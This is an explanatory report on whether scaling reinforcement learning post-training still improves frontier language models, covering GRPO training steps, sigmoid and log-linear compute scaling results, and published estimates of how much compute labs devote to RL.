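# Whether scaling reinforcement learning across many domains still improves frontier AI models

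## What reinforcement learning post-training is and what the two sides dispute

Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training is a stage in building a large language model that comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure changes the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Since about 2024, RL has done much to turn chatbots into systems that work through long mathematical problems, write and test software, and operate other programs. Researchers and analysts disagree about how much more it can improve models. Some think laboratories have applied RL to only a small part of the work people do on computers, so extending it to the rest could bring large gains. Others think the leading laboratories already use it heavily and have made the easiest gains.

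A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it, as Nathan Lambert of the non-profit Trillium Labs explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). In pretraining, the simpler stage, the model makes this prediction over a very large body of text, and training adjusts its internal numbers after each error to make the token that actually came next more likely. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but it only continues documents. If it receives a bug report, it may well write a second bug report.

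Post-training makes the base model useful. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods: supervised finetuning, where the model imitates worked examples; preference finetuning, where it learns from judgements about which answers are better; and RL with verifiable rewards, where it learns from scores that a program can compute, such as whether an answer matches or a test passes. The dispute concerns this last method and its extensions. It is attractive because people only need a way to recognise a good solution and don't have to write one out. The research group Epoch AI notes, however, that imitation is more practical when good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader, or enough variation between attempts, is hard to get.

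### One training step

The best-documented version of the training step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used for its R1 model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the procedure. It starts with a task from an environment, which consists of one or more tasks, the tools the model may use, and a grader. The model makes several complete attempts at the task, from a few to hundreds. These attempts, called rollouts, differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The grader gives each rollout a reward.

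Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, and many implementations then divide this difference by the group's standard deviation. The update makes tokens more probable if their rollout has a positive advantage and less probable if it has a negative one. The push is proportional to the advantage, with a limit on how much one step can change the probabilities.

Suppose the task is to repair a function that mishandles leap years, and the grader runs a set of tests. The model makes eight rollouts, and the third and sixth pass. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the group's average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

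| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage divided by 0.433 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 (pass) | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 (fail) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantages add up to zero, and the rarer outcome carries more weight, so each success here counts three times as much as each failure. If six of the eight rollouts had passed, each success would have counted +0.25 and each failure −0.75. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so when a passing rollout tries an unproductive approach first, training reinforces that approach too. Training separates useful steps from useless ones only over many groups.

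If all eight pass, the average is 1, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, and the update does nothing. The same happens if all eight fail, because every advantage is 0 − 0. *RePO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method, identifies this as a particular problem with tasks that are too easy or too hard. With eight rollouts, a task the model solves 25% of the time produces a group with both passes and failures about 90% of the time. This falls to 8% for a task with a 1% success rate and about a third for one with a 95% success rate.

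When a model makes several attempts at each problem, researchers can report its success as pass@1, the share of problems it solves in one attempt, or pass@k, the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. They make pass@1 steadier by averaging over many attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. A model could have a pass@1 of 50% on two sets of problems, and so the same ordinary benchmark score on both, but a very different pass@8. In one set, it solves half the problems every time and the other half never, so pass@8 is also 50% and no group of attempts provides a training signal. In the other, it solves every problem half the time, so pass@8 is above 99% and almost every group provides a signal.

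Successful training therefore leaves fewer useful problems, as the model comes to always solve tasks it used to solve only sometimes. When Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem once the model's pass rate on it reached 90%, the run was on track for a higher final score than when they kept sampling every problem. On the hardest problems, the model can't start learning unless it already has some chance of finding the right solution, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out. This is one reason laboratories buy so many worked examples from human experts. Patel and AJ describe how narrow the range of usable problems can be. For one stage of RL on its Qwen-3 model, Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, but each had to be new to the model, as challenging as possible and still within its reach. Finding such pairs takes a lot of filtering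 and repeated trial runs, and the next model needs a different set.

Large laboratories may not use the group average at all. Patel and AJ expect them to stay with variants of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward, and that prediction serves as the baseline. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches over more than 1,200 training runs and found that PPO generally performs better with small batches, while GRPO catches up as batches grow. PPO also needs fresh tasks, because once the critic can predict a task's outcome perfectly, the difference between reward and prediction is again zero.

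### The two positions

The case for a large unused opportunity in RL starts with the training step, which can run on any task that has a grader, not only mathematics and code. Where there is no answer key, a second model can grade against a written rubric. For medical questions, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the rubrics. In June 2025 Patel and AJ judged that laboratories were spending little on RL compared with pretraining, and they expected RL to spread across hundreds of specialised domains. Half a year later, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major capability gains were coming from more RL compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also reported steady returns.

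The boldest version goes further than adding domains one by one. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes it as the laboratories' central bet: train on millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of environments, and the model will pick up general problem-solving skill, including how to keep going for weeks on an ambiguous project. On this view the enormous appetite for data hardly matters, since a laboratory pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. (Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, sets out the bet in order to question it.)

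The opposing side can accept that RL has worked, because it argues that labs already apply RL across many domains. Qwen-3's second RL stage covered more than 20 domains in 2025. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, summarises two open recipes from early 2026. Kimi K2.5 went through joint RL on coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks, and GLM-5 went through separate stages of reasoning, agentic and general RL. The richer closed labs have probably done at least as much. An executive at the data company Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that RL made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

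If RL training already covers many domains, further gains have to come from scale, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that these gains require very large multiples of compute. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), forecast that better environments would keep progress on its existing trend, not push it above that trend. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, said in a discussion that 张 published in Chinese in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that pretraining ran into diminishing returns, and that RL solved that problem but then had diminishing returns too.

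Some of this evidence is dated. The remark about low spending is from mid-2025, and in November 2026 Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, wrote that post-training had gone in 18 months from a fairly lightweight process to the core lever of frontier progress. Anyone who still argues that RL is underused now has to point to domains where it has been applied little or not at all. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because people use the word "saturated" for at least four different claims.

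### Four meanings of "saturated"

One claim is that a training run with a particular model, set of tasks and recipe has stopped improving. Khatri and colleagues make this precise by fitting a curve that levels off at a ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute. Different recipes had different ceilings in their experiments, so a run that has leveled off may need a better recipe, harder tasks or a new base model. In the discussion that 张 published, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model company Zyphra, said that training indefinitely on the same base model levels off, which is why people eventually train a new one.

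A second claim is that the next increase in scores would cost more than it is worth, even if scores still rise with compute. Whether this is true depends on how much each point of improvement would earn and what chips cost, so the answer can differ between richer and poorer laboratories and change from year to year.

People also use "saturated" to mean that every common kind of work already has environments. On this question, the evidence favours those who see room for expansion. The same Scale AI executive described laboratories as diverging, with some pursuing coding and others enterprise or consumer tasks, which would make little sense if they had all covered everything. Millidge expects models to lag in many rare kinds of work, even those they could learn, because nobody will allocate the compute. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*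 finds the past year's progress concentrated in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity, with law, architecture and sales changing far less. But it attributes the difference to how hard such work is to simulate, which also makes quick gains there unlikely.

The last meaning concerns transfer, or improvement in domains the training did not include. A laboratory could keep adding domains and find that each one improves performance only in that domain. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu et al., 2026) compared open models before and after RL, and also trained models on single domains. The models improved substantially on tasks similar to the training data, but the gains carried over inconsistently to other tasks and could vanish on those that required a different pattern of reasoning. Millidge is more hopeful. He told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*,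 that RL already generalises in practice, though he could imagine a future in which models excel at everything people put into a training environment and still fall short on other tasks.

A hypothetical laboratory shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. It has trained a model on 10,000 coding tasks, and the model now always solves 7,000 of them and never solves the other 3,000. Every group of rollouts therefore has zero advantage, the curve is flat, and more compute on those tasks doesn't improve the model. The same laboratory has no environments for insurance claims. When it builds a first batch, the model settles a quarter of the claims correctly. As in the leap-year example, nine groups in ten carry a signal, and early progress takes little compute. The laboratory's coding run is saturated, but its coverage of domains is far from complete. If training on insurance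 claims then doesn't improve the model's contract drafting, transfer has also run out, with dozens of domains still to train.

Weak transfer between domains only partly supports the saturation side, although it is often taken as evidence for it. It weakens the argument that training on enough environments will produce general skill. But it also means that models can still improve in domains that laboratories have neglected, because training elsewhere has not already delivered those gains. Laboratories would have to train on each of these domains separately to get them.

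### Which kind of scaling is in dispute

"Scaling RL" is also ambiguous. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Lambert separates three projects. The most conservative adds data and domains to the present method, without a major algorithmic breakthrough. A harder one applies RL to tasks where feedback is sparse and may take hours or days to arrive, as in scientific experiments. The third is continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing in response to use after release.

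He rated their chances very differently. Adding data and domains was already under way when he wrote, in mid-2025. Continual learning would need a scientific breakthrough, which nobody can schedule. He was slightly pessimistic about sparse feedback. Rollouts for mathematics and code then took 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, while the tasks people hoped to reach would take 1 million to 100 million, perhaps with a single score at the end to spread across all those tokens. But he acknowledged that sceptics had been wrong before. Many researchers had expected mathematics and code to need graders for each intermediate step, but simpler methods prevailed.

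Performance on long tasks can also improve without any training on their final outcome. OpenAI's Deep Research spends millions of tokens on one query. OpenAI said it trained the product on browser and tool-use tasks, with the same methods it used for its earlier o1 model. Lambert infers that RL made the individual steps more reliable, while prompting and longer running time combined them into a long task. If so, the conservative project can improve performance on more long tasks than its description suggests.

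The dispute is mainly about that conservative project. Sparse feedback limits which domains it can cover, and so how many are left to add. A laboratory can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and compare the results, but it cannot argue the same court case eight times before the same judge or found the same company eight times in the same market (Dwarkesh Patel uses both kinds of work as examples). Without a group of comparable attempts, there is no average to measure each attempt against. Some of this work will become trainable through simulation, or by being split into pieces that a grader can score. Laboratories cannot yet add the rest as training domains, however common or valuable the work may be.

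## How performance rises with compute in a single training run

A laboratory can check whether an RL run still has room to improve by plotting the model's score against the compute used so far. The best public evidence is that this curve eventually levels off for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Meta and Anthropic have reported steady gains without mentioning a plateau. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a curve that levels off is almost straight in the middle, so gains there look steady.

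### The sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues describe the rise with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on the run, and R(C) is the model's average pass rate at that point on problems held out from training. R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, so A − R₀ is the most the run can gain. The last factor is the share of that gain achieved so far, which climbs from 0 towards 1. C_mid is the compute at which the share reaches one half, and the exponent B sets how steep the curve is around that point.

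When B is 1, the share simplifies to C / (C + C_mid), which is easy to work out by hand.

| Compute spent | Share of the total gain | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 9% | |
| 1 × C_mid | 50% | 41 points |
| 10 × C_mid | 91% | 41 points |
| 100 × C_mid | 99% | 8 points |

The first two tenfold increases in compute add 41 points each, so the first three measurements lie on a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. Extending that line predicts another 41 points from the next tenfold increase, but the actual gain is 8. More frequent measurements help a little, because the half-steps add 15, 26, 26 and 15 points. However, between about a third of C_mid and three times C_mid, the bend is too slight to see in noisy data, so a curve that looks straight cannot show how near the plateau is.

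B also determines how much compute the rise takes. A run with B = 1 needs 81 times as much compute to reach 90% of its total gain as to reach 10%. With B = 1.92, the value Khatri and colleagues fitted for their main recipe, it needs about 10 times as much.

### How well the law predicted real runs

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They first changed one design choice at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reverted them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The longest run trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. Another run trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model in which only part of the network processes each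 token, for 50,000 GPU-hours.

Early results predicted later ones well. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, the sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half of the run closely followed the predicted curve. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 on the same early data from the longest run, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem, but the run levelled off near 0.65.

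Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because early training didn't follow the curve reliably. Three runs of the same recipe gave fitted ceilings that differed by up to 0.015, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The curve also describes only stable runs. Their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as too many rollouts hit the length limit before finishing.

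### What moved the ceiling

Higher numerical precision produced the most striking improvement. The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. When Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer to 32-bit arithmetic, which shrinks this mismatch, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Part of the apparent limit on what the model could learn therefore came from rounding errors.

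The ceiling also depended on the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into updates. Two newer loss functions, CISPO and GSPO, had much higher ceilings than the widely used DAPO. Longer rollouts, bigger batches and a bigger model also raised the ceiling, as these fitted values show.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
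| Same, with rollout limit raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Same, with batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
| Joint mathematics and code run, mathematics score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
| Joint mathematics and code run, code score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

Some of these changes look bad at first. The run with longer rollouts has a higher ceiling than the run with standard settings, but at 2,542 GPU-hours it has made only about 6% of its total gain, while the standard run has made half of its own. A laboratory that compared the two at that point would pick the standard settings.

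Other choices mainly changed how fast the run approached its ceiling. These included how to normalise advantages, how to average the loss over rollouts, and whether to penalise long answers. Sending each new version of the model to the rollout generators without waiting for a full batch to finish also saved a lot of compute.

However, the division between ceiling and speed is not clean. When Khatri and colleagues removed ScaleRL's components one at a time, every version reached nearly the same ceiling, even the one without the precision fix. Higher precision had greatly improved a fragile recipe, but it added little to the more robust ScaleRL, at least on the smaller model. It did help again on Scout. The ceiling therefore depends on the combination of model, problems and recipe, and can't be inferred from any one component.

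### Two domains in one run

The joint run on mathematics and code is the most relevant to training across many domains. Each domain's score followed its own sigmoid and stayed on its predicted curve when the run continued. Adding code did not measurably lower the ceiling for mathematics, which was 0.595 in the joint run and 0.610 when the model trained on mathematics alone, a difference within the margin of error.

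The gains in code were spread over a much wider range of compute than those in mathematics. Reaching 90% of the total gain takes about 9 times as much compute as reaching 10% for mathematics, and about 56 times as much for code. Based on the fitted values, mathematics has made 97% of its gain by 16,000 GPU-hours and code 92%. So a single run can be almost flat in one domain while noticeable gains remain in another. This result comes from one mixture of two domains, both with automatic graders, and Khatri and colleagues call it preliminary.

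### A fixed model and fixed data

Khatri and colleagues limit their formula to a fixed model and fixed training data. In their experiments, more compute meant going over the same 52,000 or so problems again. A first pass usually took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so most of a long run was repetition. They did not test adding new or harder problems after the curve flattens.

Changing the model had a large effect. Scout's ceiling was 0.10 higher than the smaller model's, and Scout overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. A flat curve for one model is therefore weak evidence about how much RL could improve the next one.

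The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Runs with small batches kept improving on the held-out problems after their scores on outside benchmarks had stalled, so a rising curve can overstate a run's useful progress.

### Why the curve levels off

Khatri and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it fitted their data. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, instead use the training procedure to derive a curve that levels off. They represent the model by a single number, its expected reward, and work out how GRPO's updates change it. Rewards push the number up and a penalty for drifting from the starting model pulls it back, so the curve levels off where the two balance.

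Their equation also accounts for momentum, which optimizers commonly use to carry part of each update into the next. Momentum makes the reward rise slowly at first. If training starts with no accumulated momentum, the share of the total gain after t steps is 1 − (1 + ωt)e^(−ωt), where ω is a rate that depends on the training settings. The share is 26% when ωt is 1, 59% at 2, 91% at 4 and 99.7% at 8.

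Ghosh and colleagues tested this by training three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. The equation accounted for at least 91% of the variation in training reward. But they took the existence of the balance point from earlier work, and they have to measure the rate early in a run because the theory doesn't predict it. The theory also reduces a whole model to one number, which is exact only in much simpler systems.

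This account is also hard to apply to the larger study, because Khatri and colleagues left out the penalty for drifting from the starting model and their runs still levelled off. Something else must have contributed, most likely the shrinking supply of problems that still provide a training signal. Ghosh and colleagues also saw this supply shrink. For their 7-billion-parameter model, every rollout in a group eventually received the same score on a substantial share of problems.

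A run that has reached its balance point looks the same on a chart of average reward as one that has run out of useful comparisons. A laboratory can fix a shortage of useful comparisons by training on problems of suitable difficulty, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend tracking both the average reward and how much rewards vary within each group.

### Spending the same compute differently

A plateau can also come from dividing the compute budget poorly. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures compute as the total number of rollouts, which is the product of three factors: problems per batch, rollouts per problem, and updates. Its experiments used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to find the best split at each budget.

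With more rollouts per problem, scores rose more slowly but kept improving for longer, so the best number of rollouts grew with the compute budget, up to a point. On easy problems, which the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number grew to 512 per problem, and using as many as 2,048 brought no further improvement. On hard problems, which the starting model solved at most about 6% of the time, it stopped growing sooner. Many of the additional rollouts went to problems the model never solved, and more frequent updates on the others were a better use of compute.

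More rollouts help partly because an update that improves the model on one problem can make it worse on another. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups of rollouts spread the improvement more evenly across problems. Larger groups also made the model more likely to get all four of four attempts right on easy problems and at least one right on hard ones.

This seems to conflict with the results of Khatri and colleagues, who saw almost no difference between 8 and 32 rollouts per problem, and Ghosh and colleagues, who saw much the same average training curve with 4 and 16. But neither group tried anything near 512. Khatri and colleagues also kept the total batch size fixed, so more rollouts per problem meant fewer problems in each batch. They expected that clearer differences might appear with much larger batches.

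A run that has flattened with 8 rollouts per problem may still improve with 128. A laboratory that adjusts how it splits compute as its budget grows can keep gaining after any single setting has levelled off, but these gains also run out if the model and problems stay the same. When Cheng and colleagues cut the problem set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of rollouts per problem stopped rising at 256, and using 512 led to overfitting and lower scores on held-out problems.

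### Reports of log-linear gains

Two reports from frontier laboratories describe performance that rises in a straight line instead of leveling off. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports that the company's new model improved log-linearly with the number of RL steps on both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data, meaning that each metric gained a constant number of points for every tenfold increase in steps. Accuracy on tasks outside the training data also rose smoothly. Because pass@16 improved too, the model was not simply becoming more consistent on problems it could already solve in a few attempts.

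Meta's curves are useful because they come from a large commercial run, but they are hard to compare with the sigmoid law. They measure training in steps rather than compute, and the compute per step probably changed during training. Meta penalised long reasoning, and on some tests the model's answers grew longer, then much shorter, then longer again. Meta's description gives neither the total compute nor an estimated ceiling, and it uses "log-linear" only for results on the training data, where a model can improve partly by seeing the same tasks repeatedly.

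Amodei's statement covers more kinds of work but gives less detail. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel remarked that RL had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that other companies had published log-linear gains on mathematics contests (OpenAI's curves for o1 and o3 are the best-known examples), and that Anthropic saw the same pattern on "a wide variety of RL tasks".

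He has access to Anthropic's internal results, so this is evidence that its RL gains extended beyond mathematics and had not stopped by early 2026. But he has a commercial interest in people believing that scaling works. He didn't name the tasks, the size of the gains or the range of compute, or say whether the scores came from held-out problems.

He also didn't say whether each line followed a single run or connected several models. If it connected several, the line could have kept rising even though every run levelled off, because each new model would start a new curve with a higher ceiling. In the same conversation, he said RL began with mathematics contests, expanded to code and then moved on to many other tasks. A laboratory that keeps adding tasks isn't training on fixed data. His statement is therefore evidence that Anthropic's RL programme as a whole still brings gains, but it doesn't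 show that any particular run lacks a ceiling.

It is often unclear from published data which curve is right. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues (not the group behind the rollout study) found that the two formulas fitted almost equally well at first. When they extended their runs, one stayed closer to the straight line and the other bent towards a plateau. The runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) were too short to estimate a ceiling reliably, so the researchers used a log-linear approximation. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the sigmoid to theorem proving. Its estimated ceiling moved by only 1.1% when the researchers left out some of the data, but they still treat the estimate as a supplement to long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

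A pass rate can't keep rising log-linearly forever, because it can't exceed 100%. A model that starts at 50% and gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute would reach that limit after five such increases. Some flattening therefore comes from the way researchers measure performance.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The study used agents that play video games, not language models. Their average game score was a poor basis for predicting the results of larger runs, so Zheng and colleagues compared agents on the same game levels and gave them Elo ratings, as used in chess. These ratings have no upper limit, and they rose log-linearly with compute. In the game Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points, enough for the better agent to win about 78% of comparisons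 on the usual Elo scale.

The fitted line predicted ratings at up to 100 times the compute of the smaller runs. But in Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with the compute budget. Zheng and colleagues connect this to interference between the skills an agent is learning, and conclude that some RL environments may have no dependable scaling law. A laboratory moving into a new domain would have to measure the curve there rather than assume it resembles the one for mathematics.

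## How much compute the labs have put into reinforcement learning

How much further labs can scale RL depends partly on how much compute they already use for it. In early 2025, the best-documented RL run used a few percent as much compute as pretraining. By July 2025, xAI described using roughly as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and in February 2026 the coding company Cursor reported using more. Labs have therefore scaled RL too far for anyone to argue that it has room to grow simply because they have barely started. The amounts are much less certain than the overall increase, because the companies with the largest budgets have published ratios and charts instead of totals.

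| Date | Model | Public information on RL compute | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, 3.75% of pretraining | Developer's figure |
| April 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, under 1% of pretraining | Developer's figure for the hours, outside estimate of the percentage |
| April 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% of pretraining | Outside estimate |
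| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | About 10 times o1 | Chart without units |
| July 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | About equal to pretraining | Developer's statement and chart without units |
| February 2026 | Cursor Composer 1.5 | 20 times Composer 1, with all post-training above pretraining | Developer's statement |
| May 2026 | Cursor Composer 2.5 | 85% of total compute, including some training that is not RL | Developer's statement |
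| May 2026 | A family of "Think" reasoning models | 1.4 million GPU-hours, 17% of total compute | Developer's figure |
| October 2026 | Evon-RL-Gen, for Indian languages | 763 GPU-hours, 1.4% of recorded GPU-hours | Developer's figure |

### From a few percent to parity

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by applying RL directly to the base model, without first training it on worked examples. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 GPU-hours for this RL run and compare it with the pretraining of the base model, DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens and covered 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of about 2.66 million GPU-hours. The RL run therefore used 3.75% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost about $200,000.

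Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* quotes a January 2025 essay in which Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL. He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

OpenAI's evidence is a chart from the launch of o3 that plots scores on a mathematics contest against training compute, with o3 using about ten times as much as o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis included, but Epoch AI infers that it shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if that were all the training it had. The chart gives the ratio between the models' compute but not the amounts, so it doesn't show whether o3's RL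 compute was large or small relative to its pretraining compute.

xAI apparently used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining in Grok 4. *Grok 4* (xAI, 2025) describes using a cluster of 200,000 chips for RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute of any earlier run. A chart from the launch showed the two stages at about the same size. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that Grok 4 used ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. xAI also says new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times as compute-efficient, and it's unclear whether the tenfold figure includes that improvement.

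Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours in total and cost $490 million, based on statements from xAI that Epoch describes as often vague. If RL used half of that compute, it took about 123 million H100-hours, more than a thousand times as much as the R1-Zero run six months earlier. xAI's cluster could have supplied that much in about 26 days, so the figure is at least feasible.

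Cursor, which trains its own models for its coding assistant, said in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining. Scores on its internal coding benchmark were still rising. But the announcement gives no absolute compute figures, and a modest RL run can use more compute than pretraining if the base model is small enough. The model is also specialized for coding.

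Cursor later built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and RL, nearly six times the compute in the Kimi checkpoint. That 85% includes training other than RL, so the RL share is lower by an unknown amount.

The shift toward RL has been uneven, as developers with smaller budgets show. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an accounting of energy use by a group that trains its own reasoning models, attributes about 1.4 million GPU-hours to RL. That is 14 times R1-Zero's total but only 17% of the group's compute, even when the compute used to generate training data is excluded. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours of RL, against about 17,200 for supervised finetuning and 25,100 for the main phase of continued pretraining. RL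 therefore made up less than 2% of the listed GPU-hours for a reasoning model released eight months after Cursor's announcement.

A high RL share doesn't have to mean a large RL run, either. If a lab pretrains a smaller model, its RL share rises even when its RL compute stays the same. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that GPT-5 had the smaller final training run, although OpenAI's spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

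### Estimating RL compute from outside

When a developer publishes no total, an outsider can estimate one from the design of the run. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers:

RL compute = tasks × rollouts per task × tokens per rollout × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

The number of tasks includes repeats, so a task that the model attempts in three training steps counts three times. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, these are a small part of the total. For the last factor, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate a token and, in some recipes, 2 more to run the token through a reference copy of the model. Updating the model on the token takes about 6 more, as in pretraining, which brings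 the total to 8 or 10.

Epoch AI applied this method to Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters whose technical report describes the RL stage.

| Quantity | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 90 | |
| Tasks per step | 64 | 5,760 tasks |
| Rollouts per task | 8 | 46,080 rollouts |
| Tokens per rollout | about 10,000 | 461 million tokens |
| Parameters | 14 billion | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ |
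| FLOP per parameter per token | 6 | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

Epoch AI counted only the compute used to update the model. Adding 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generating the rollouts raises the estimate to 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, still less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute. The least certain input is the average rollout length, which Epoch AI estimated by eye from a graph. If the true average was 20,000 tokens, the estimate would double.

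The amount is so small partly because Phi-4-reasoning had first learned to imitate the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini. Nvidia likewise trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Other companies did much of the RL behind these models, and the models' own RL totals don't include it.

This method can produce large errors, as an estimate for DeepSeek-R1 shows. Before the GPU-hours for R1-Zero were available, Ege Erdil estimated for Epoch AI that R1's RL had generated about 2 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, this comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of pretraining compute. But R1-Zero's 100,000 H800 GPU-hours could have supplied at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, even at the hardware's theoretical maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 5% to 20% of that speed, which is more realistic for RL, the run would have performed between 2 × 10²² and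 7 × 10²² FLOP. R1 went through different training stages from R1-Zero, but that hardly explains a gap of about eightfold or more. Outside estimates for closed models also rely on guesses about the number of tasks and rollouts, so their margins of error should be at least as wide.

The formula also leaves out grading. Grading takes little compute for a coding task with a test suite, but many newer environments use a second model as the grader. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, divides the cost of RL into 43.8% for rollouts, 43.5% for updates and 12.7% for the grader. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommends that every RL paper publish this breakdown alongside its total, because the same number of FLOP can go toward a larger model, more rollouts, more updates or better feedback.

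### GPU-hours and FLOP give different shares

A developer who reports GPU-hours will show a higher RL share than one who reports FLOP for the same training run. The reason is utilisation, the fraction of a chip's maximum arithmetic speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for RL. (Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%, so even the assumption is uncertain.)

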